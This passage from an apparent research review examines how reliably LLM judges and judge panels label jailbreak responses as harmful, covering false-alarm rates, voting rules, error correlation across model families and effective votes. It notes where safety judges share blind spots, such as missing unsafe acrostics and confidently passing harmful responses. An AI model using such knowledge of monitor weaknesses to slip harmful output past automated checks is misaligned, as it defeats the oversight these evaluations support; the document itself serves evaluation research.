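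Evaluators built by big organisations also make large errors on adversarial responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses an ensemble of judges that passes 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the combinations its developers tried. At those error rates, a model with a true harm rate of 10% would have a reported rate of 42%. The benchmark therefore grades each model against a fixed reference system, and its developers warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. The comparison removes errors common to both systems, but a judge that raises more false alarms on one than on the other will still distort the grade.

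*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese safety judges, recommends reporting the false alarm rate separately for safe responses to risky requests. A separate rate would have revealed WildGuard's problem with these responses, which is easy to miss when the test set includes many ordinary questions.

### Four judges near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, makes the strongest claim about distribution shift. It concludes that judges of adversarial responses do little better than guessing. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, first unchanged as a baseline and then with several kinds of automated attack. A fine-tuned judge from StrongREJECT scored every response, and people labelled only responses it had flagged.

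The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves and hired annotators for another 4,272, a total of 6,642. The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. People found 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the labelled flags were false alarms. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.)

Four fine-tuned local judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) labelled a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, on which guessing would score 50%. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unchanged requests correctly, compared with 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses,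 JailJudge's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, so it could barely rank harmful responses above harmless ones.

False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 100 harmless attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

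### How far the coin-flip result reaches

A good judge can have low accuracy on a sample of flagged responses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge has 90% recall and 95% specificity. It flags 90 harmful responses and 45 harmless ones, so it is right about 945 of the 1,000 (94.5%). Of the 135 responses it flagged, it is right about only 90 (67%). If a researcher balances those flagged responses so that half are harmful, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, because it labels all of them harmful.

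None of the four judges in the study had done the flagging, so they could have been more accurate on the flagged responses than they were. A second fine-tuned judge was therefore little use for checking the first one's flags. This doesn't show that these judges are wrong half the time on all responses, because the sample excluded the plain refusals that most judges label correctly. It also excluded any harm that StrongREJECT had missed, so the corrected success rates remove false alarms without adding missed harm.

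The study did not test paid judges or general models prompted to act as judges. The researchers excluded proprietary models partly because submitting harmful text for judging had often led to account suspensions. All four judges date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer local judges such as Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard.

The human labels measure whether the model tried to comply, not how dangerous its response was, so instructions that would never work still counted as harmful. A judge that looks for usable information would label some of those responses harmless and be marked wrong. The broad definition can't explain the false alarms, however, because people found most of the flagged responses harmless even under it, and a stricter definition would have left even fewer harmful ones.

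### When the judges agreed and were wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested whether agreement among its four judges predicted that they were right. It measured agreement with a concordance score, where p is the share of judges that label a response harmful:

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when all four judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers averaged it over the responses to each of the 100 requests and found no reliable relationship with the judges' accuracy. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The judges' average scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

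The researchers then collected 971 responses that at most one of the four judges had labelled correctly, and released them as a test set called JudgeStressTest. To check that these were hard for judges in general, they tested each judge on responses that the other three had all labelled incorrectly. Three of the judges got between 17% and 30% of these right, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

The judges may find the same responses difficult, but a simpler explanation, that they all flag too much, could also produce this result. Suppose four judges each flag 80% of a balanced set at random, independently of one another. Each is right half the time. The responses that three of them get wrong will nearly all be harmless, because judges who flag too much make most of their mistakes on harmless responses. The fourth judge will be right on only about 21% of the responses the other three get wrong.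 Flagging too much is still a shared fault that a majority vote won't correct, but it doesn't mean that particular responses fooled every judge.

The researchers also released ReliableBench, a set of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy on these is 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to select the requests and to score the judges. A study limited to harms that judges recognise easily also could not measure other harms.

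Agreement was much more informative in the audit by Chang and colleagues. When WildGuard and Qwen3Guard gave the same label, they were right 91% to 94% of the time, and when they differed, Qwen3Guard was right about 60% of the time. Their sample included clear refusals and clear compliance, which two judges can easily both label correctly, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* had removed most of the easy refusals before its judges voted.

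## How panels from several model families are built and combined

Researchers usually choose a panel's judges from different model families because a majority vote can't correct a mistake the judges share. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this when GPT-4 was the usual judge. It replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judge labelled answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, and the most common label won. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

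| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but it barely beat its best member on two and lost to Haiku on HotpotQA. GPT-4 was sensitive to its prompt, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of its gap with the panel. The results are good evidence that small judges could replace GPT-4 on this task, but weaker evidence that three judges are better than one well-chosen judge. The task was easier than judging harm because each judge had a correct answer to compare with.

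### Why researchers mix families

One reason to use judges from several model families is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own family's responses more favourably than other judges do. On one set of questions, Verga and colleagues found that each judge model got its most inflated score when it judged itself. The panel's errors varied less across the judged models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 as a judge.

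A panel dilutes self-preference without removing it. Suppose three judges each give their own family's responses an extra point. The panel's average then gives all three families an extra third of a point, so comparisons among them are fair. A model from a fourth family gets no bonus and looks a third of a point worse than it should. It is cleaner to choose judges from families that aren't being tested, as Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) did in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. This also avoids the need to measure self-preference, which is easy to confuse with general leniency, as with Gemini's scores in Keeman and Keeman's study.

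Mixing families may also catch harmful content that one developer's models miss. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a girl fights a sexist boy and other girls laugh as he cries. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B all passed it, while Qwen3 8B and a small Gemma 4 model flagged it. People could reasonably disagree about whether the story is harmful, but more copies of Llama would probably have passed it too.

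Chen and colleagues then tested all 20 possible trios from six small open-weight models against the three copies of Llama. The table shows the median result for the mixed trios.

| Model that answered | Precision, mixed | Precision, three Llamas | Harmless flagged, mixed | Harmless flagged, three Llamas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 52.5% | 43.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 28.7% | 23.6% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
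| Phi-4 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 23.1% | 32.8% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.0% | 34.0% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Mixing raised precision on the two GLM models and lowered it on the two Qwen models, where the mixed trios caught more harm but produced more than twice as many false alarms. The reference labels came from a much larger Qwen model. A second model agreed with it on 99 of 100 responses, but the larger Qwen had labelled only nine of those harmful. The experiment also can't separate the effect of mixing from the quality of the members, because the researchers tested only Llama in triplicate.

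The last reason to use a panel is that it can cost less than a flagship model. Verga and colleagues' panel was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. At the prices given earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and a hosted Gemma 4 31B would together label 100,000 responses for about $31, compared with $600 for a flagship model. Haiku alone would cost $7.50, so cost favors a panel over a flagship but not over a single cheap judge. On their own machine, a researcher can run three judges one after another in the same memory, but the job takes about three times as long as with one judge.

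### Which judge labels which responses

In the simplest design, every judge labels every response. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for fine-tuned models, used Qwen3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B this way and took the majority label. The three judges were unanimous on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses, and pairs of judges agreed 36% to 53% of the time. If three judges chose between two labels at random, they would be unanimous 25% of the time, and any two would agree 50% of the time. This comparison is rough because the responses came from 15 benchmarks, some of which may have had more than two labels. Three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so the final labels alone don't show how little the judges agreed.

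A cheaper design has one judge label everything and a second judge, from another family, re-label a sample. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled almost 496,000 responses, and GPT-5.4 Nano re-labelled many of those from five of the 24 models. On the basic English requests, DeepSeek counted 16.0% of responses as refusals and GPT counted 12.0%. They disagreed on 151 of 2,880 responses, and in 133 of them only DeepSeek labelled the response a refusal. This is partly because DeepSeek more readily applied a rule that steering the user towards a different goal counts as a refusal.

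The second judge changed the measured refusal rates much more than the comparisons between them. Martorell and colleagues compared how often models refused basic requests for help taking power with how often they refused versions with a named nationality or an AI agent as the user. The two judges agreed on the direction of 71 of the 75 comparisons. The guardrail study *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found the same pattern when judges from three providers re-scored its saved responses. The main result kept its direction under every judge, but the attack success rates changed. Researchers who save the responses they collect can run this check later without querying the tested model again.

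*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) requires a mean pairwise kappa of at least 0.6 on 200 responses to pass such a check. Its three judges, Llama Guard 3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, come from only two families. The two Llama judges have related training, so their agreement with each other could raise the mean kappa.

The second judge may also be wrong. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used Qwen2.5 32B as the main judge and Llama Guard 3 as the check. Llama Guard labelled 45% of empty responses unsafe, apparently because the requests were harmful. About half of one model's responses to the harm-related prompts were empty, so these labels would have badly distorted the comparison. The paper counted empty responses as safe instead.

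A panel can also save work by sending only disagreements to another judge or a person. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of responses. A third judge that labels only those responses produces the same results as a three-judge majority, with 2.32 labels per response instead of 3. If a person settles the disagreements correctly, accuracy rises to 96%. On the other 4%, both judges give the same wrong label, so the person never reviews those responses.

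Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, used disagreement among a human annotator and two models to decide which human labels to check. They built HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 responses to jailbreak attempts, and had each response scored from 1 to 10 by a person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. If the three scores spanned more than two points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the models' scores. This caught errors by the first annotator that the models did not share, but left any shared errors in place. The labels may also slightly favour GPT-4o when researchers test it against them, because people reviewed the responses where it disagreed with the first annotator but not those where both made the same mistake.

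### What the voting rules do

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Five such judges would reach 94.2%. When measuring harm, though, the kind of error the vote removes also matters. Suppose each judge has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags). If a response counts as harmful only when two judges both flag it, the false-positive rate falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but recall also falls, to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The table applies several rules to 1,000 responses, 200 of them harmful.

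| Rule for calling a response harmful | Harmful flagged, of 200 | Harmless flagged, of 800 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 180 | 80 | 26% |
| Both of two judges flag it | 162 | 8 | 17% |
| Either of two judges flags it | 198 | 152 | 35% |
| At least two of three flag it | 194 | 22 | 22% |
| All three flag it | 146 | 1 | 15% |

Changing only the rule for combining verdicts moves the reported rate from 15% to 35%, even though every judge is equally accurate and the true rate stays at 20%. A strict rule makes sense when false alarms do the most damage, as with attacks that make thousands of attempts. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges from different developers confirmed it. Flagging a response if any judge calls it harmful works better for finding dangerous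 responses for a person to read.

A description of a unanimous panel needs to specify which verdict required unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) used panels of open-weight judges that accepted database code only if every judge approved it. A harmfulness panel that passed responses by this rule would flag a response if even one judge objected, rather than only if every judge did.

Keeping the number of votes preserves information that is lost in a yes-or-no result. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a response is harmful when judges are independent: the number of harmful responses with a given vote count divided by the number of all responses with that count. Among the 1,000 responses above, about 49 harmful and 22 harmless ones would get exactly two votes, so a response with two votes has a 69% chance of being harmful. With one vote the chance is 3%, and with three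 it is over 99%. Real judges share some mistakes, so three votes are weaker evidence than this. Using the large Qwen model's labels, Chen and colleagues still found that the share of harmful responses rose with each additional vote. They suggest logging responses with one vote and sending those with two for closer review.

A panel can be less accurate than its best member even when the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the weaker judges sometimes outvote the better one. If the other two are right 80% of the time, the majority reaches 92.8%. Researchers therefore need some human labels before they choose the members. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest using pairwise agreement to choose judges for more consistent results, but the judges that agree most could also be those that make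 the same mistakes.

### Averaging scores when one judge is lenient

When judges give scores, researchers often take the mean. Suppose three judges rate the safety of a response from 0 to 5, and anything below 3 is a failure. Two judges give a bad response 2 and the third gives it 5. The mean is 3, so the response passes even though two judges failed it. If the third judge gives every response a 5, a response fails only when the other two judges' average is below 2, which is a full point lower than the original threshold.

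Three of the seven open-weight judges that Keeman and Keeman screened gave almost everything a 4 or 5. Such a judge distorts failure counts more than rankings. If two stricter judges give one model an average of 2 and another an average of 4, adding a third judge that always gives a 5 moves the panel's averages to 3 and 4.33, which preserves the order but shrinks the gap by a third.

Taking the median, or turning each score into a label and then voting, would fail the response in the example, but neither method fully removes the lenient judge's influence. Under a two-of-three rule, if one judge passes everything, a response fails only when both of the others fail it, which lowers recall in the earlier example from 97% to 81%. If two judges pass everything, every response passes.

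*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies how training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. A locally run Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini score every response. The researchers calculate how much the rate of bad behaviour changed according to each judge, adjust for how far that rate could have risen, and then average the two results rather than the raw scores. As a simplified example, if one judge's rate rises from 2% to 10% and the other's from 12% to 20%, both show an increase of 8 points, so the difference in strictness doesn't affect the average. But a judge that passes nearly everything would show almost no increase, and averaging it in would halve the measured effect.

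None of these methods corrects a bias that all the judges share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored AI systems' diagnoses of hospital patients. The three judges agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage over the mean, but their combined score was consistently stricter than expert panels' scores. The researchers calibrated the combined score using 300 expert scores.

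### Panels that judge refusal and harm

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran one of the largest tests of two local judges on the same responses. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B each labelled over 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, producing about 14.3 million labels in all.

The Llama and Qwen judges agreed closely on how often models refused harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.990 between their rates. For Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, the rates were 8.61% and 8.71%. The correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. The Llama judge labeled 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to toxic prompts as harmful compliance, while the Qwen judge labeled 1.12%. Most disagreements involved responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise found that judges agreed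 most about refusal on prompts about violence.

When harm is this rare, two judges can agree on nearly every response and still report very different rates of harm. Even if these two judges never flagged the same response, they would have disagreed on at most 1.23% of responses to those prompts, so raw agreement would have been almost 99%, hiding the difference.

Al Hasan and Biswas used the Llama judge for their main results instead of combining the votes. One of those results is that Llama models rarely give harmful answers. Self-preference could have contributed to that finding, or the Qwen judge may be stricter with every model. Comparing the two judges' rates for models from other families would help distinguish these explanations.

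Reese and colleagues combined the votes of three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Kimi K2. They used published case descriptions to create 16 messages written as if from people with delusions or hallucinations, and collected answers from four models. Each judge checked every answer against seven criteria, such as whether it validated the delusion. Two human raters agreed on the reference verdicts. They had no clinical training, but psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write the criteria.

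The majority vote reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. With only 448 judgments, the difference between the jury and Gemini is negligible, so the researchers could have saved money by using Gemini alone, but they needed the human labels to know that. A researcher choosing one judge without those labels could have picked Kimi, and the jury did better than its members' average of 0.66. The jury's agreement also varied by criterion, with a kappa of 0.97 for whether the answer failed to suggest professional help but 0.34 for whether it embellished the delusion.

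Martorell and colleagues' test of panels shows how a majority vote can overrule the only judge that notices a rare harm. They compared six judges with human labels on 60 responses. For refusal, the best single judges were right on 87% and panels of three and five on 85%, a difference of one response. For harm, GPT-5.4 Nano had a kappa of 0.47, Grok 4.3 had 0.21, the other judges were near zero, and both panels scored 0.00. The panel of three included DeepSeek, which had labelled no response harmful, so a response counted as harmful only if both other judges flagged it. Human labellers had found only six of the 60 responses harmful, which is too few to rank the judges.

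### Judges that debate

Lin and colleagues' system uses a debate between agents to judge responses. It first passes obvious refusals and picks five safety issues relevant to the case. A critic agent then argues that the response is unsafe, and a defender agent looks for innocent explanations. After up to three rounds, a third agent reads the exchange and scores the response from 1 to 10. All three agents use the same model, so this isn't a cross-family panel.

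The system's kappa with the human labels was 0.733 when Qwen3 14B filled every role. GPT-4o judging alone reached 0.759, but the debate cost 46% as much at mid-2025 prices. Without debate, the Qwen system scored 0.571. One round raised that to 0.696 and three rounds to 0.733, while a fourth and fifth lowered it slightly. One round produced about three-quarters of the gain from three rounds, at 70% of the cost.

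The improvement came from making one model consider both sides, so combining models with different training isn't the only way to improve small judges. Lin and colleagues compared their system with single judges and with another multi-agent method that used the same Qwen models, but not with a simple vote among models from different families. Their results therefore don't show whether a researcher who can run several calls per response should use them for a debate or a mixed panel.

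## How often judges from different families make the same mistakes

In the earlier voting example, three judges that were each right 80% of the time reached 89.6% accuracy by majority vote because their errors were independent. If all three get the same 200 of 1,000 responses wrong, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

Real judges fall between these extremes. In this invented example, two judges each get 200 of 1,000 responses wrong:

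| | Judge B wrong | Judge B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Judge A right | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

With independent errors, both judges would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the responses, or 40. Here they are both wrong on 100. Error correlation puts this excess on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For two judges with the same error rate, the formula is

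error correlation = (share both get wrong − error rate²) / (error rate × (1 − error rate))

which gives (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a standard model of correlated votes. It predicts that three judges with this correlation would reach only 82.7% by majority vote, so most of the gain from 80% to 89.6% disappears.

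Two judges that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of responses, even if they never make the same mistake. Researchers therefore can't infer error correlation from agreement alone and need human reference labels to calculate it.

### Effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts error correlation into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey sampling. A survey of nine people from one household carries less information than a survey of nine strangers, because people who live together often give similar answers. For k judges, the formula is

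effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

The average correlation in Kohli's main test was 0.391, which gives these results:

| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

At this correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. Choosing judges whose errors overlap less helps more than adding judges. The least correlated trio in Kohli's panel was worth 1.95 independent votes, about as many as five typical judges.

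### The nine-judge test

Kohli's nine judges came from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tests were about language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three tests had 1,000 items labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers.

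| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error pattern but voted independently. The real panel scored 7 to 22 percentage points below the simulated one. The best single judge roughly matched the real panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three tests. That judge was Qwen3 32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench.

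When all nine judges gave the same label on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. The 9.1% figure probably understates the problem for harm labels, because MNLI has two wrong labels per item, while a harmfulness judge that chooses between two labels has only one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of those they split between the two wrong labels, so they weren't unanimous. If all 51 had counted as unanimous, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong 15% of the time.

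More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without reference labels. It assumes that judges err independently, so it can treat agreement on a wrong answer as evidence of accuracy. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with others', gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

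Asking the judges to reason before answering made matters slightly worse. Their error correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### How much the family matters

In Kohli's main test, the two OpenAI judges had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Llama judges 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 between judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude and Gemini. Taking the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 from an average group of seven, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

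*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small family effect among 27 judges. The judges used records of AI agents operating computers to decide whether each agent had completed its task. The average kappa was 0.731 within families and 0.709 across them. These figures measure agreement between verdicts, which is high partly because the judges were often right. But two judges with the average accuracy of about 84% and independent errors would have a kappa below 0.5, so the judges must have shared many errors.

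The judges also shared a bias toward accepting unfinished tasks, which was every judge's most common error and accounted for two-thirds of all errors. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best one by only about a point. On 99% of the records, at least one judge in the pool was right, but with two possible verdicts this means only that the judges were rarely all wrong together.

Sharing a family matters more when two models are closely related. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked judges to mark the step where a coding agent first went wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in 52 of 57 cases. The next most similar pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, also from OpenAI, agreed in only 21. Putting both GPT-6 models on a panel would mean paying for two nearly identical sets of votes.

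Sampling the same model repeatedly adds even less. When Yang and colleagues did this at a temperature of 0.7, the error correlation between a judge's votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Five votes from one of the Qwen3 judges are therefore equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax judge to about 1.3 to 1.4. Panels that mixed families under a shared prompt also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

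*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, covering over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every judge on a panel with a more accurate model could therefore make the panel's errors rarer but more alike.

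The 60% figure doesn't transfer to harm labels, because two judges that both mislabel a response as harmless have necessarily given the same wrong answer. The more relevant measure for a harm panel is how often both judges are wrong on the same response. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this in a test where 20 models rated how well job applicants fitted a position. The models' departures from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65 on average. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings themselves, since an unusual rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

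### Judges built differently

A judge built in a different way might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The tasks included grading essays and chatbot replies.

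On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three ordinary judges gave 252 verdicts, of which 96.0% repeated Jev's error. If the judges' errors were independent, about 50% would have done so. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Using each developer's more expensive model changed the result for Jev little. The judges' median verdict never significantly beat the most accurate judge.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. Where several people rated an item, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. That weakens the case that Jev and the other judges share a blind spot, but a researcher who relied on the judges' agreement would still have been misled about how people rated those items.

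### When every judge accepts a false claim

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often three small open-weight judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) all make the same mistake. A panel that sends only disagreements to a person would miss these mistakes. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in true statements to make them false, then asked the judges to accept or reject each statement without looking anything up.

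The correlation between the judges' misses was 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names, close to Kohli's figure for much larger models. To avoid counting statements that were too hard, the researchers then looked only at false statements that GPT-4o had rejected. All three judges accepted 15.9% of those with changed numbers, about three times the rate expected from independent errors. For changed names, the rate was 3.1%, 18 times the expected rate.

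Using larger judges didn't reduce shared mistakes. On 190 false scientific claims, the three small judges unanimously accepted 10, while a panel of larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models unanimously accepted 21. When the small judges were given a trusted source to check each claim against, their unanimous errors fell to zero. Harm labels rarely have an equivalent source, because deciding whether a response gives a criminal useful help requires judgement as well as facts.

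### Why judges share mistakes

Part of the correlation arises because some items are hard for every judge. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people who labeled them had chosen the label counted as correct. But when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. This test can't rule out that the judges share errors because some items are easy for people but hard for language models.

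Prompt wording seems to matter less. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. But all nine judges received the same question each time, and a faulty question can mislead them all, as in the earlier study of AI agents working in a team.

Shared training data is a likely reason that judges from different families make the same mistakes, but researchers can seldom test this because most developers don't disclose their data. Decider's developers disclose some of theirs, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol to label part of the training set. A model trained on another model's labels could easily learn the other model's mistakes, even if the two are from different families.

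Similar safety training could add to the overlap in errors on harm labels. If judges learn much the same definition of harm in training, as Alloula and colleagues' results suggest, they would make the same errors where that definition differs from the researcher's. But Alloula and colleagues did not measure error correlation, and Rao and Callison-Burch say they can't separate the possible causes with their data. Shared training is probably the main cause, but the evidence for this is mostly that the measured effects of difficulty and wording are small.

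### What carries over to harm labels

The formula and the warning that judges from different developers may not be independent apply to any kind of label, but the value of 0.391 does not carry over to other kinds. Agreement among the three local judges in *Latent Safety Probes* ranged from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.84 depending on the scenario, so how often they make the same mistakes probably varies too. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that judges' agreement with people also depends on the criterion. For task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people, but for two more subjective criteria it was only 58% and 66% as high.

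Seven safety judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) agreed only weakly as a group (kappa of about 0.23), partly because some looked for compliance and others for listed categories of harm. This kind of disagreement doesn't make a panel more informative, because some of its members are measuring the wrong thing.

There is some direct evidence that harm judges miss some of the same responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten responses that people had labelled harmful but Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one, the same one that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had flagged, and Qwen3Guard caught two. Where Jev was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a second judge helps most where the first is uncertain. All seven judges in *Who Judges the Judges?* missed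 most unsafe acrostics, where the first letters of the lines spell out a message, but they differed on other formats.

A researcher who measures error correlation for harm should calculate it separately for harmful and harmless responses. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful, and two judges each independently miss a random half of those but never raise a false alarm. The error correlation over all responses is still 0.47, because both judges make errors only on harmful responses. Both are too lenient, and a lower threshold for flagging might fix that, but it might not help if they missed the same harmful responses.

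Mistakes in the human labels also inflate the measured error correlation. If two judges are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, but 5% of the reference labels are wrong, the judges will appear to have an error correlation of 0.25 because both will usually disagree with the same faulty labels.

### What panels are still good for

A panel is a reasonable choice when the researcher doesn't know which judge is best. In Kohli's MNLI test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, 4.5 points more than the 67.5% a researcher would expect from picking one judge at random.

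*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence for panels. Models from seven families judged whether product listings supported claims about attributes such as colour and material, using three prompts per model. The average error correlation among these 21 judges was 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The full panel still reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one. Three families with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one family with three prompts averaged 89.9%, so mixing families helped more than varying the prompt.

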